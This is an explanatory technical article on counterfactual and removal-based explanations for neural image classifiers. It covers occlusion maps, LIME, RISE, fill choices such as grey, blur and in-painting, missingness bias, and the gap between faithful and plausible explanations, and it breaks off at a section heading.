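# Counterfactual explanations for neural network classifiers: removing or altering inputs, gradient saliency, and faithfulness

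## What it means to ask a classifier "what if this were absent?"

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision is a statement or example that shows how the input would have to differ for the output to differ. Most of the classifiers concerned are neural networks that sort photographs into classes, and nobody can tell why such a network made a decision by inspecting it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small network to predict law students' grades from three facts about each student, and even that network had 941 weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A network for photographs has millions. Changing the input and observing the output doesn't require understanding the weights. Much of the research is about a weakness of this method, which is that the output may change because of what the edit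 added rather than what it removed.

### What a classifier takes in and gives out

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a number for each of a fixed list of classes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network is convolutional, which means that its early layers slide small learned filters across the image, and each later layer works on the results of the one before. It returns 1,000 numbers, one for each class in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train it. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives high probabilities to the labels that people attached to the training images. It uses only the images and labels, and nothing specifies which parts of a picture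 the network should use.

The raw number for a class is its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers apply a function called softmax, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p(class) = exp(logit of that class) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

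Take a classifier with only three classes, and a photograph for which it produces the logits 4, 2 and 1.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 54.6 | 84.4% |
| cat | 2 | 7.4 | 11.4% |
| rabbit | 1 | 2.7 | 4.2% |

The probabilities always add up to 100%, so each one depends on the logits of all the classes. Suppose an edit to the photograph lowers the cat logit from 2 to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probability of "dog" rises to 93.6%. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images to represent a class, because the probability of a class can be increased by lowering the logits of the others. "Classifier score" can mean either quantity, so a report that the score rose after an edit is ambiguous unless it specifies which. Softmax also has no option for "none of these".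 A photograph of a bare wall still gets three probabilities that add up to 100%, which matters when an edit removes an object from a picture.

### Three questions about one photograph

Suppose the photograph shows a dog in its owner's arms, and the classifier gives it the scores in the table. Someone who asks why the classifier labeled it "dog" could want to know several different things.

The simplest question is which part of the picture mattered, and the usual answer is an attribution map, which scores each feature of the input (here a pixel or a region) by how much it mattered to the output. For images, people also call this a saliency map and draw it as a heat map over the photograph. Simonyan and colleagues computed theirs from the gradient, which measures how fast the class's logit changes when one pixel's value changes very slightly.

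Or the person may ask whether the classifier would still favour "dog" if the owner were not in the picture. To find out, one replaces the owner's pixels with something else, runs the classifier again and compares the scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, note that psychologists call this kind of reasoning a subtractive counterfactual, and that John Stuart Mill described it in the nineteenth century as the method of difference. Zeiler and Fergus tested a similar image, which contained a dog and several human faces. One internal part of their network responded most strongly to the faces. Yet when they covered one part of the image after another with a grey square, the probability of the correct class dropped when the square covered the dog, not the faces. The strong internal response to the faces therefore did not mean that the classification depended on them.

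A third question is what would have to change for the classifier to choose "cat". The answer is another photograph, perhaps with a shorter muzzle and different ears, or a sentence describing one. Wachter and colleagues use "counterfactual explanation" in this sense. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, but would have granted it had the income been £45,000 and everything else the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Unlike "why dog?", this question also specifies the alternative, which matters because the features that separate this dog from a cat need not be the ones that separate it from a rabbit. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, argue from the philosophy of science that every request for an explanation has the form "why E rather than F?", even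 when F is unspoken.

An attribution map and a counterfactual explanation therefore make different kinds of claim. The map ranks the features of the existing input and doesn't describe any particular altered photograph. A counterfactual specifies one altered input and the resulting output, so anybody with access to the classifier can check it in a single run. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) treats a gradient map as a counterfactual too, but about changes too small to see. For example, changing one pixel value from 232 to 233 lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%. A person who asks about the owner, however, means removing the owner entirely.

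Researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual explains why a classifier made its decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) think that it does not, at least explicitly. In their example, telling a loan applicant that her credit score was too low explains why the bank refused her, while telling her that another $10,000 of income would have been enough shows her what to do next. White and colleagues object that a counterfactual alone leaves out how much each feature matters and how the features combine. Wachter and colleagues think it does explain the decision, because the system returns that decision only while the fact named in the counterfactual holds.

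If changing part of an input flips the classifier's output, then the output depended on that part, given the rest of the input. The flip doesn't show how much that part contributed, and a failure to flip shows even less. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a counterfactual has to change an applicant's race to change the result, then race affected that decision, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. White and colleagues discuss a related problem, which philosophers illustrate with two vandals whose stones hit a window at the same moment. Either stone would have broken the window, so taking away just one changes nothing. Similarly, if the head and body of a dog in an image are each enough for the classifier to output "dog", covering only the head will hardly change the score, and a hasty reader will wrongly conclude that the head played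 no part.

### The counterfactual concerns the model

The counterfactual changes only the owner's pixels, which leaves the dog hanging in mid-air, and concerns only the numbers that the classifier returns for the resulting image. It does not describe what would have happened if the owner had been away that afternoon. In that case, the dog would have been on the floor or in another room, and there might have been no photograph.

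Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactual statements describe what a system believes, which need not match reality. In their example, a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" can be true of him without supporting astrology. Covert and colleagues similarly distinguish causes inside the model from causes in the world, and add that causes in the world are hard to establish from observational data. Causes inside the model are much easier to establish, because anyone with a copy of the network can rerun it on the same photograph with one thing altered.

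The real-world effects of a change matter when someone plans to act on the explanation. Verma and colleagues note that an applicant who earns another degree also gets older, so advice to change one value and hold the rest fixed may be impossible to follow. These effects can be ignored when explaining a decision that a classifier has already made about a photograph, but the altered picture is then odd. Few training photographs show a dog in mid-air, and a network's behaviour on an input unlike its training data (an out-of-distribution input) may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary ones.

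### Where the methods came from

Two of the basic techniques for image networks date from late 2013. Zeiler and Fergus published occlusion, the grey-square method, in November, and Simonyan and colleagues published gradient saliency maps for convolutional networks in December, crediting a similar earlier technique for Bayesian classifiers. Philosophers had worked on counterfactuals for decades (David Lewis's book on them dates from 1973), but counterfactual explanation got its name in machine learning in 2017, from a paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell on European data protection law. They wanted people who had been refused something by an automated system to get a usable reason without the company having to disclose its model. They named as the closest earlier work a method by David Martens and Foster Provost that removed words from a web page until a classifier no longer labelled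 it "adult". Their own examples were tables of personal data. They thought that researchers had to learn to characterise real images before using the approach on them, because the smallest change that flips an image classifier tends to be invisible to people. By 2020 Covert and colleagues could list 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and Verma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers with algorithms for generating counterfactuals.

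### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose an attribution map for the photograph highlights the dog and not the owner. Most people would accept it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's decision basis, meaning the features the model used and what it computed from them. The map is plausible because viewers can see that the photograph shows a dog, but they can't tell from this how the network reached its output.

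Suppose that in the training images people mostly held dogs in their arms, while cats lay on sofas. The network could learn to treat a forearm across the picture as a sign of "dog". The forearm would then be a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but doesn't define it. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a road behind a car. A faithful map for this network would highlight the forearm rather than the dog, even though a map highlighting the dog would look more plausible.

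A saliency map can highlight the dog for reasons that have little to do with the classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed practically the same however many layers they randomized. These maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network and would highlight a dog simply because it has many edges. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed the test, so the result is evidence against certain methods, and against judging maps by eye, more than against saliency maps in general.

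Even a saliency map that depends on the network may show only a location. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a dog photograph with maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same, and both highlight the dog. Researchers usually present only one such map, and anyone shown only the husky map would have taken it for a good explanation. This is a single example in a paper that argues for a position, so it shows that maps for different classes can look alike, but not how often they do.

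Training a network to produce better-looking maps does not reliably solve the problem either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines methods that steer a network's explanations during training, in a controlled setting where the images contain a known shortcut. More plausible maps did not mean that the network relied less on the shortcut. In one condition, most of the gradient maps moved off the shortcut patch and onto the object, but a measure of how well the maps matched the network's behaviour gave mixed results. Another paper states its conclusion in its title, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026).

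Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need them. An explanation can also help people in their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, even though every highlight would be false. They worry most about cases such as a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation that does not match what the model did.

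Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach in any case. Rudin observes that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no. The degree is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions. The same holds for image classifiers. Researchers can inspect every multiplication in the network, but nothing marks which of them amount to a reason. One common proxy is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the score falls, which requires the same operation as the question about the owner.

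### A network cannot run on a hole

That operation is harder than it sounds. Call the classifier f, the owner's pixels R and the rest of the photograph K. The wish is to know f(K), the score for the photograph without the owner. For an ordinary network there is no such quantity. The function takes 150,528 numbers, and if some of them are missing there is nothing to compute. As Covert and colleagues put it, most models require all their features, so that removing one is more complicated than withholding it. (Some models do train with missing features, and for them the problem is smaller.) One has to supply other numbers in place of R. Call these the fill, r. The effect that one measures is then

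f(K, R) − f(K, r)

Both terms have something where the owner was. The result compares the owner with the fill, and every removal is also an insertion.

No pixel value means "nothing here", because every value is a colour. On the ordinary colour scale zero is black, which is also the colour of many cats. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every input, so zero in their network meant the average colour instead. Mucsányi and colleagues list black, grey and pink among the possible fills, as well as "in-painting", in which a program makes up content to suit the surroundings. If the owner is painted grey, the dog rests in the arms of a grey figure with a human outline, and a network that relied on the outline still has most of the information it used. In-painting might replace the owner with a sofa, and sofas went with cats in the imaginary training set above. White and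 colleagues describe a general dilemma in which black pixels can push the whole image outside anything the classifier met in training, while a blur may stay so close to the original that it understates what the region contributed. When a fill shifts predictions in a systematic way that the lost information does not account for, researchers call the effect missingness bias.

Suppose that replacing the owner with a grey fill lowers the "dog" score from 84% to 60%, while replacing the owner with garden lawn raises it to 95%. Both scores are correct readings of the classifier's output. But the drop of 24 percentage points compares the owner with grey paint. Someone told only that removing the owner lowered the score by that much would need to see the results of other fills before attributing any of the drop to the owner.

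## Covering one part of an image at a time

Users of occlusion, the grey-square method, first have to choose the patch size, the step (how many pixels the patch moves between positions), and which score to record.

The method first runs the classifier on the unaltered photograph and records the score of the class in question. It then covers the top left corner with a patch, runs the classifier again and records the drop in the score. It repeats this, moving the patch one step at a time, until the patch has covered every part of the image.

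When the step is smaller than the patch, the patches overlap, and each pixel has several drops, one for each patch that covers it. The map commonly shows the average of these drops at each pixel. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) does this with a 5-by-5-pixel window that moves one pixel at a time.

A drop can also be negative, meaning that the patch raised the score. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) show a cockatoo whose face supports the label "cockatoo" while parts of its body count against that label. They think the white body counted as evidence for the network's second choice, "white wolf".

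### The first occlusion maps

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. For every position of the grey square, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the top label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest internal response was to the lettering on the bodywork, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most. Together with the photograph of the dog and the human faces, these examples convinced them that the network was locating objects.

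Three photographs are too few to establish how often that happens. The answer "tennis ball" shows that the network needed the dog's face for "Pomeranian", and that the ball was the best remaining evidence once the face was covered. It doesn't show that the ball contributed to the original answer.

Other networks do depend on the surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues used a refined form of occlusion to test three of them on a photograph of a hot-air balloon. AlexNet, the simplest of the three, seemed to rely more on the sky around the balloon than the other two did.

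### How many runs it takes

If an image is 224 pixels wide and high, and a patch 32 pixels wide and high moves 8 pixels at a time, the patch can start at pixel 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 192. That gives 25 positions across and 25 down, so the map takes 625 runs of the classifier, plus one for the untouched image. Moving the patch one pixel at a time would give 193 positions each way and take 37,249 runs, to produce a finer but similar map.

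The computation increases further when each position needs more than one run. Zintgraf and colleagues moved a 10-by-10-pixel patch one pixel at a time and tried ten different fills at each position. That takes 462,250 runs for a 224-by-224-pixel image, and they report averages of 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. Hardware has improved since, but images can also be much larger. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, describes occlusion as feasible only for selected pieces of an image.

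### Probability, log-odds or logit

When a classifier is nearly certain, covering a patch can remove a good deal of evidence and hardly change the probability. Suppose that covering a patch in one photograph lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.60, and that covering a patch in another lowers it from 0.999 to 0.99. The probability falls much further in the first photograph. The odds, p / (1 − p), have no upper limit, and they fall by a factor of 6 in the first photograph (from 9 to 1.5) and by a factor of about 10 in the second (from 999 to 99). The second patch therefore has the larger effect on the log-odds, which are the logarithm of the odds.

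| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 2.3 |

Zintgraf and colleagues use log-odds, to base 2, and call the fall the weight of evidence.

Within a single photograph, probability and log-odds rank individual patches in the same order, because every drop starts from the same score and log-odds rise whenever probability does. Averaging over overlapping patches can still make the two scales rank pixels differently. For example, an uncovered photograph might have a score of 0.999. One pixel lies under two patches, one of which lowers the score to 0.5 while the other has no effect. Another pixel lies under two patches that each lower the score to 0.8. The average drop in probability is larger for the first pixel (0.25 against 0.20), but the average drop in log-odds is larger for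 the second (5.5 against 3.5).

Even single patches can rank differently by logit than by probability, because the logit for one class leaves out the other classes. The photograph with logits of 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "rabbit" had an 84.4% probability of "dog". If covering some fur lowers the dog logit to 3 and the cat logit to 0, the probability of "dog" is still 84.4%. A map drawn from probabilities would leave the fur blank, while a map drawn from logits would mark it as evidence for "dog". Both maps are right, because the fur is evidence for "dog" but stronger evidence for "cat".

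Zintgraf and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of elephants, where the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The three maps looked alike before softmax because the same features support each kind. They differed after softmax, and showed that the ears decided between the classes. The probability map is therefore more useful for explaining why the network chose one kind of elephant over another. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes attribution methods in general for not clearly distinguishing logits from probabilities.

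### Patch size

The map depends on the size of the patch. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered parts of the same image with grey squares of several sizes, and the maps concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. They attributed this to the network being nonlinear, so that the effect of removing a group of pixels isn't the sum of the effects of removing each one. For example, a dog's ear is still recognisable with one pixel missing, so removing single pixels may have little effect even if removing the whole ear has a large one.

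They also tested these sums by removing random sets of pixels and comparing the change in the score with the total of the drops from removing each pixel on its own. In all their experiments, the correlation between the two declined as the sets grew, though for simple networks it stayed fairly high up to medium-sized sets. A map made with tiny patches is therefore a poor predictor of how the score would change if a whole object were removed.

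Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried squares of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and a dog. They settled on 35 as a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Zintgraf and colleagues preferred 10 for ImageNet photographs. They were surprised that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but found it hard to interpret which pixels counted for the class and which against it. Very large windows blurred the map. For skin lesions, *What evidence does deep learning model use to classify Skin Lesions?* (2018) compares windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 pixels and settles on 15.

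All of these choices rest on how the maps looked, which is a test of plausibility. A 90-pixel patch may give an ugly map but still show correctly whether the network needs the dog's head. It is probably better to treat each size as a test for features of that size, and to report results for more than one. The choice also matters because Selvaraju and colleagues later used occlusion as the reference for judging how faithful other maps were.

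### Squares and segments

A square placed without regard to what is in the picture can cover half an ear along with some of the curtain behind it, and a drop in the score could come from either. The alternative is to divide the image into superpixels, which are connected areas of similar pixels. The ear may then be one superpixel and the curtain another. Covering 50 superpixels one at a time also takes only 50 runs.

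The program that draws the segments groups pixels by local similarity and doesn't recognize objects, so it may put a brown ear in the same segment as the brown sofa behind it. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes automatic segmentation as unacceptable when something partly hides an object or the image is noisy, and notes that noise can make the segments very unequal in size. Covering a large segment may then lower the score simply because it hides more of the image. *LIMEcraft* lets people draw the segments by hand, which helps with outlines but makes the segments depend on their own idea of what the parts are.

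Some features extend across the whole image. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No segment or square of any size can be responsible for that label, because the tone is everywhere.

### Covering many parts at random

Covering one patch at a time tests each part of an image while the rest stays visible. In game-theoretic terms, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, occlusion measures what a patch adds when all the other features are present, and ignores what it adds to any smaller set. Occlusion can therefore miss evidence that appears twice in the image, because covering one copy leaves the other visible. Two widely used methods instead cover many parts at once, in random combinations, and then estimate how much each part mattered.

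Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the first, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It starts by dividing the image into segments. For each sample it draws at random how many segments to keep and which ones, turns the others grey, and runs the classifier. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the defaults of the published program as 50 segments and 1,000 samples. Write z₁ = 1 if the first segment is visible and 0 if it is grey, and likewise for the rest. LIME then looks for a simple formula that predicts the classifier score from these switches alone:

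g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₀z₅₀

It chooses the weights w to make the following sum, taken over all samples, as small as possible:

sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the classifier score for the partly grey image, and D is its distance from the original. The factor π makes samples closer to the original count more, and σ sets how quickly their influence falls with distance. The segment weights are the explanation, and LIME limits how many can be nonzero so that people can take it in. The weights can't show differences inside a segment because, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes, the fit uses only the switches, not the image itself.

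Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph for which Google's Inception network gave probabilities of 32% for "electric guitar", 24% for "acoustic guitar" and 21% for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic, and the segments with the highest weights for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then called any animal on snow a wolf. Of 27 graduate students, 12 named snow as a feature the classifier might be using before they saw LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

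Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without segments and without a fitted formula. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) multiplies the image by random masks, which keep some areas and darken others to black. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the masks that keep it:

S(pixel) ≈ (1 / (N · m)) · sum over the N masks of f(masked image) · M(pixel)

M(pixel) is 1 where a mask keeps the pixel and 0 where it blacks it out, and m is the average value of M, here one half. To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, keep each cell with probability one half, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. The smoothing gives M values between 0 and 1 near the edges of the cells. They use cells partly because blacking out pixels independently can swing a network's score for no visible reason, and partly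 because it would allow far too many possible masks. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

A made-up example shows how the results differ. A photograph consists of a dog's head, its body and a background. The score for "dog" is 0.95 with head and body visible, 0.90 with the head alone, 0.85 with the body alone and 0.05 with neither. The background makes no difference. Suppose we run the classifier once on each of the eight combinations of visible and covered parts and weight them equally.

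| Part | Drop when covered alone | LIME weight | RISE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.925 |
| Body | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.900 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0.688 |

Covering one part at a time makes the whole dog look nearly irrelevant. The LIME weight for the head is the average score with the head visible minus the average score with it hidden, and it is large because some combinations hide the body as well. RISE ranks the parts in the same order, but its values are averages rather than drops, so a useless part doesn't get zero. Only the differences within a RISE map are meaningful. Neither method can show that the head and the body can substitute for each other, since each part gets just one number.

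On ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with LIME and with a 64-pixel sliding square moved 8 pixels at a time. They blacked out pixels in the order each map ranked them and measured how quickly the class probability fell, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. With the ResNet50 network, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and the sliding square 0.142. However, RISE used 8,000 runs per image and LIME 1,000, while a 64-pixel square at that step has only 441 positions. Some of RISE's advantage may come from the extra runs or from the choice of patch size. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE takes a lot of computation and that its maps can be noisy, especially when objects differ in size.

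The plain sliding square still performs well. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, tested it on three networks, including two transformers, which are a newer design than convolutional networks. They restored pixels in ranked order and measured how quickly the probability recovered, where a higher score is better. The sliding square scored 0.549 and their more elaborate method scored 0.539, but their method did slightly better on their combined measure and used far fewer masks.

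Random covering also changes what is measured. Covering a single patch leaves most of the photograph intact, so the drop in the score reflects something close to the original decision. RISE averages scores over images that are each about half dark, and these are probably out-of-distribution inputs. LIME's distance weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because its samples may also have most of their segments greyed out.

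## Choosing what replaces the removed part

A fill can change the classifier score more than the loss of the object does. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen give the example of a photograph of a freight car, which the convolutional network ResNet-50 labelled correctly with a probability of 83%. A grey square over part of the car lowered the probability to 39%. When LIME's grey segments covered the background and left the car visible, it fell to 0.3%. When a program filled the same segments with realistic scenery instead, the probability was 90%, so the grey fill had caused nearly all of the drop. The results from the grey fills alone would have wrongly suggested that the network needed the background more than the car.

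### Black, grey and the average colour

Painting a region in one colour removes its texture and detail, but keeps its outline and adds a flat area with sharp edges. Black is a common choice because zeros contribute nothing to a weighted sum. But Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the choice arbitrary when the fill covers only part of an image or when the network adds constants to its sums. When the fill is grey, it is usually the average colour of the ImageNet photographs.

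Sometimes an object can be identified from its outline alone. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) covered the main object in ImageNet photographs along its exact contour. Sunglasses painted black still leave a black shape that looks like sunglasses. To measure how much the outline helped ResNet-50, they cut each mask into quarters, moved the quarters to the opposite corners and compared the accuracy. This kept the fill's colour and area but removed its recognisable shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, the intact black or grey mask lowered accuracy much less, relative to the scrambled one, than did a method they developed that adds no colour. Someone using the black fill would have underestimated how much the network relied on the sunglasses.

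The colour can also mislead in the opposite direction. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out prairie grouse in images, the network often classified the images as "black grouse", another of its classes.

Agarwal and Nguyen compared how much of a removed object remains after different fills. They used four methods to fill each bird's outline in 1,000 photographs, then ran Google's Inception-v3 network on the results.

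| Fill over the bird | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| In-painted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the background, since a marsh is a clue to the kind of bird. So the replacement that leaves the lowest accuracy isn't necessarily the best. Noise may have lowered accuracy the most because it removed the most information about the bird, or partly because it stopped the network from using the marsh.

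### Blur and noise

Blurring removes fine detail but keeps colours and rough shapes. It adds little that looks unnatural, but it can leave most of the evidence in place. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs with a blur radius of 10, and the correct class still got an average probability of 32%.

Random noise removes more of the original image, but adds a grain that ordinary surfaces don't have. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) addresses a related problem. When all the removed pixels get the same value, their pattern is easy to detect and can reveal the class. The paper proposes estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise. A second network, trained to distinguish filled pixels from original ones, did much worse with this method than with a fixed colour. The method suits scattered pixels, but in a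 large hole its estimates come close to a blur.

### Averaging over plausible contents

Any single fill is one guess about what might have been there. Zintgraf and colleagues average over many guesses instead. As before, let K be the rest of the photograph and r some content for the removed part. The score without the owner is then

sum over all r of p(r given K) · f(K, r)

where p(r given K) is the probability of that content in those surroundings. Suppose that the owner's place could hold a sofa (probability 0.5, "dog" score 60%), a lawn (0.3, 95%) or another person (0.2, 84%). The average is 75%, compared with 84% for the original photograph.

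A patch has too many possible contents to list, so Zintgraf and colleagues tried two approximations. The cruder one copies patches from the same position in other photographs and ignores the surroundings. The other fits a normal distribution to small image patches and uses it to sample the contents of a 10-by-10-pixel square, given the two-pixel-wide ring around it. Taking more than ten samples made no significant difference. Maps made with copied patches highlighted pixels that their neighbours already predicted, for example in a photograph of a saxophone. Maps made with the second method concentrated more on the object.

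With this improvement, a patch scores highly on the map only if it matters to the class and is also hard to predict from its surroundings. The middle of a striped flank may score low even if the network relies on the stripes, because the surrounding stripes make it predictable. Sarpong and Commey note a practical drawback, that the method needs a model of how pixels depend on one another. A ring two pixels wide also contains no information about the object as a whole, so the sampled patches may not fit the scene.

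### The case for in-painting

Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill-v1, a generative in-painting network that takes about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor. They replaced the grey fill with its output in both the sliding-square method and LIME.

When a square lies entirely outside the object, replacing it should change the score little unless the network relies on the background. Over 1,000 images, replacing a 53 by 53 pixel square there changed the score by an average of 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with in-painting. The LIME test used 100,000 samples made from 200 photographs. About a fifth of the grey samples were labelled "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a frilly mushroom), whatever the photograph had shown. The labels of the in-painted samples were spread almost evenly over the classes.

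LIME's maps vary with the random choice of samples, and in-painting also reduced this variation on average. The gain was greatest for pictures of scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, which DeepFill-v1 completes well. For birds and medium-sized objects, the grey version was often more repeatable.

Chang, Creager and colleagues had earlier combined in-painting with a search for the decisive region in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018). They used in-painting because filling the removed region with flat colours or noise produces out-of-distribution inputs.

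### The case against in-painting

An in-painting program may redraw the part it was meant to remove. When Agarwal and Nguyen in-painted a square over part of the freight car, the program completed the car, and the probability rose from 83.2% to 84.0%. A map would mark that part as unimportant, although the picture still contains it. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise the same problem with a dog's snout, which the program may redraw if a snout is the most likely thing to find there. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, call such cases false negatives, which occur when the fill correlates too closely with the original.

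When in-painting replaces a dog's snout with a similar one, the network's output may change very little. This can correctly reflect how little information the snout adds to the rest of the picture, since the rest of the dog already implies a snout. But an explanation of the network's decision has to establish whether the network used the snout's pixels, and a small change after in-painting is only weak evidence that it didn't.

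Popescu and colleagues propose a different fill, the knockoff, which comes from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. Swapping any set of features for their knockoffs leaves the overall statistics of the data unchanged, and the knockoffs add no information about the class and correlate with the originals as little as possible. These properties are attractive, but they tested the method only on handwritten digits. Many of the knockoffs looked like a typical example of the digit or like a different digit, and generating knockoffs for photographs would be much harder.

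The other danger is that the generator's own biases shape the replacement. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept a bird and used DeepFill-v1 to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery because it had not been trained for that task. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a newer text-to-image generator to replace the highlighted pixels with content typical of the classifier's second-ranked class. The method replaces at most half the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. Medical researchers have replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue, according to the survey in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025). The change in score then reflects the difference between the lesion and what the generator produces as healthy tissue.

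The generator may also learn the same spurious associations as the classifier. Agarwal and Nguyen's in-painting program was trained on the same collection of photographs as the classifier. If most dogs in that collection were held in people's arms, both networks could learn to associate dogs with arms. When a forearm was removed from under a dog, the program might then paint a new one, and the test would miss the spurious cue it was meant to find.

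### Leaving patches out

With a vision transformer, the removed part can be left out instead of filled in. The network cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers pass information between tokens and can work with any number of them. To remove the owner, one deletes the owner's tokens after their positions have been encoded and runs the network on the rest. This removes everything in those patches and adds no colour or texture. If the owner's outline cuts through a patch, Jain and colleagues delete the whole patch, which also removes a little of the surroundings.

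Dropping tokens avoids any effect of fill colour, because there is no fill. But the remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network could in principle still use the shape of the gap, and an incomplete set of tokens is itself unusual for a network that always had all 196 in training. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far in treating this method as removal without missingness bias.

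Convolutional networks can't skip patches, because their filters slide over a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore built an approximation called layer masking. At every layer, it fills a narrow border inside the hole with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the filters don't respond to an artificial edge, and passes an updated mask to the next layer along with the result. When nothing is masked, the network's computation is unchanged. With half the patches removed at random, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy above 70%. Accuracy averaged over all amounts of removal, from none to everything, was 0.58 with layer masking, 0.24 when the removed patches were filled with grey and 0.18 when they were filled with black.

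### How Jain and colleagues measured missingness bias

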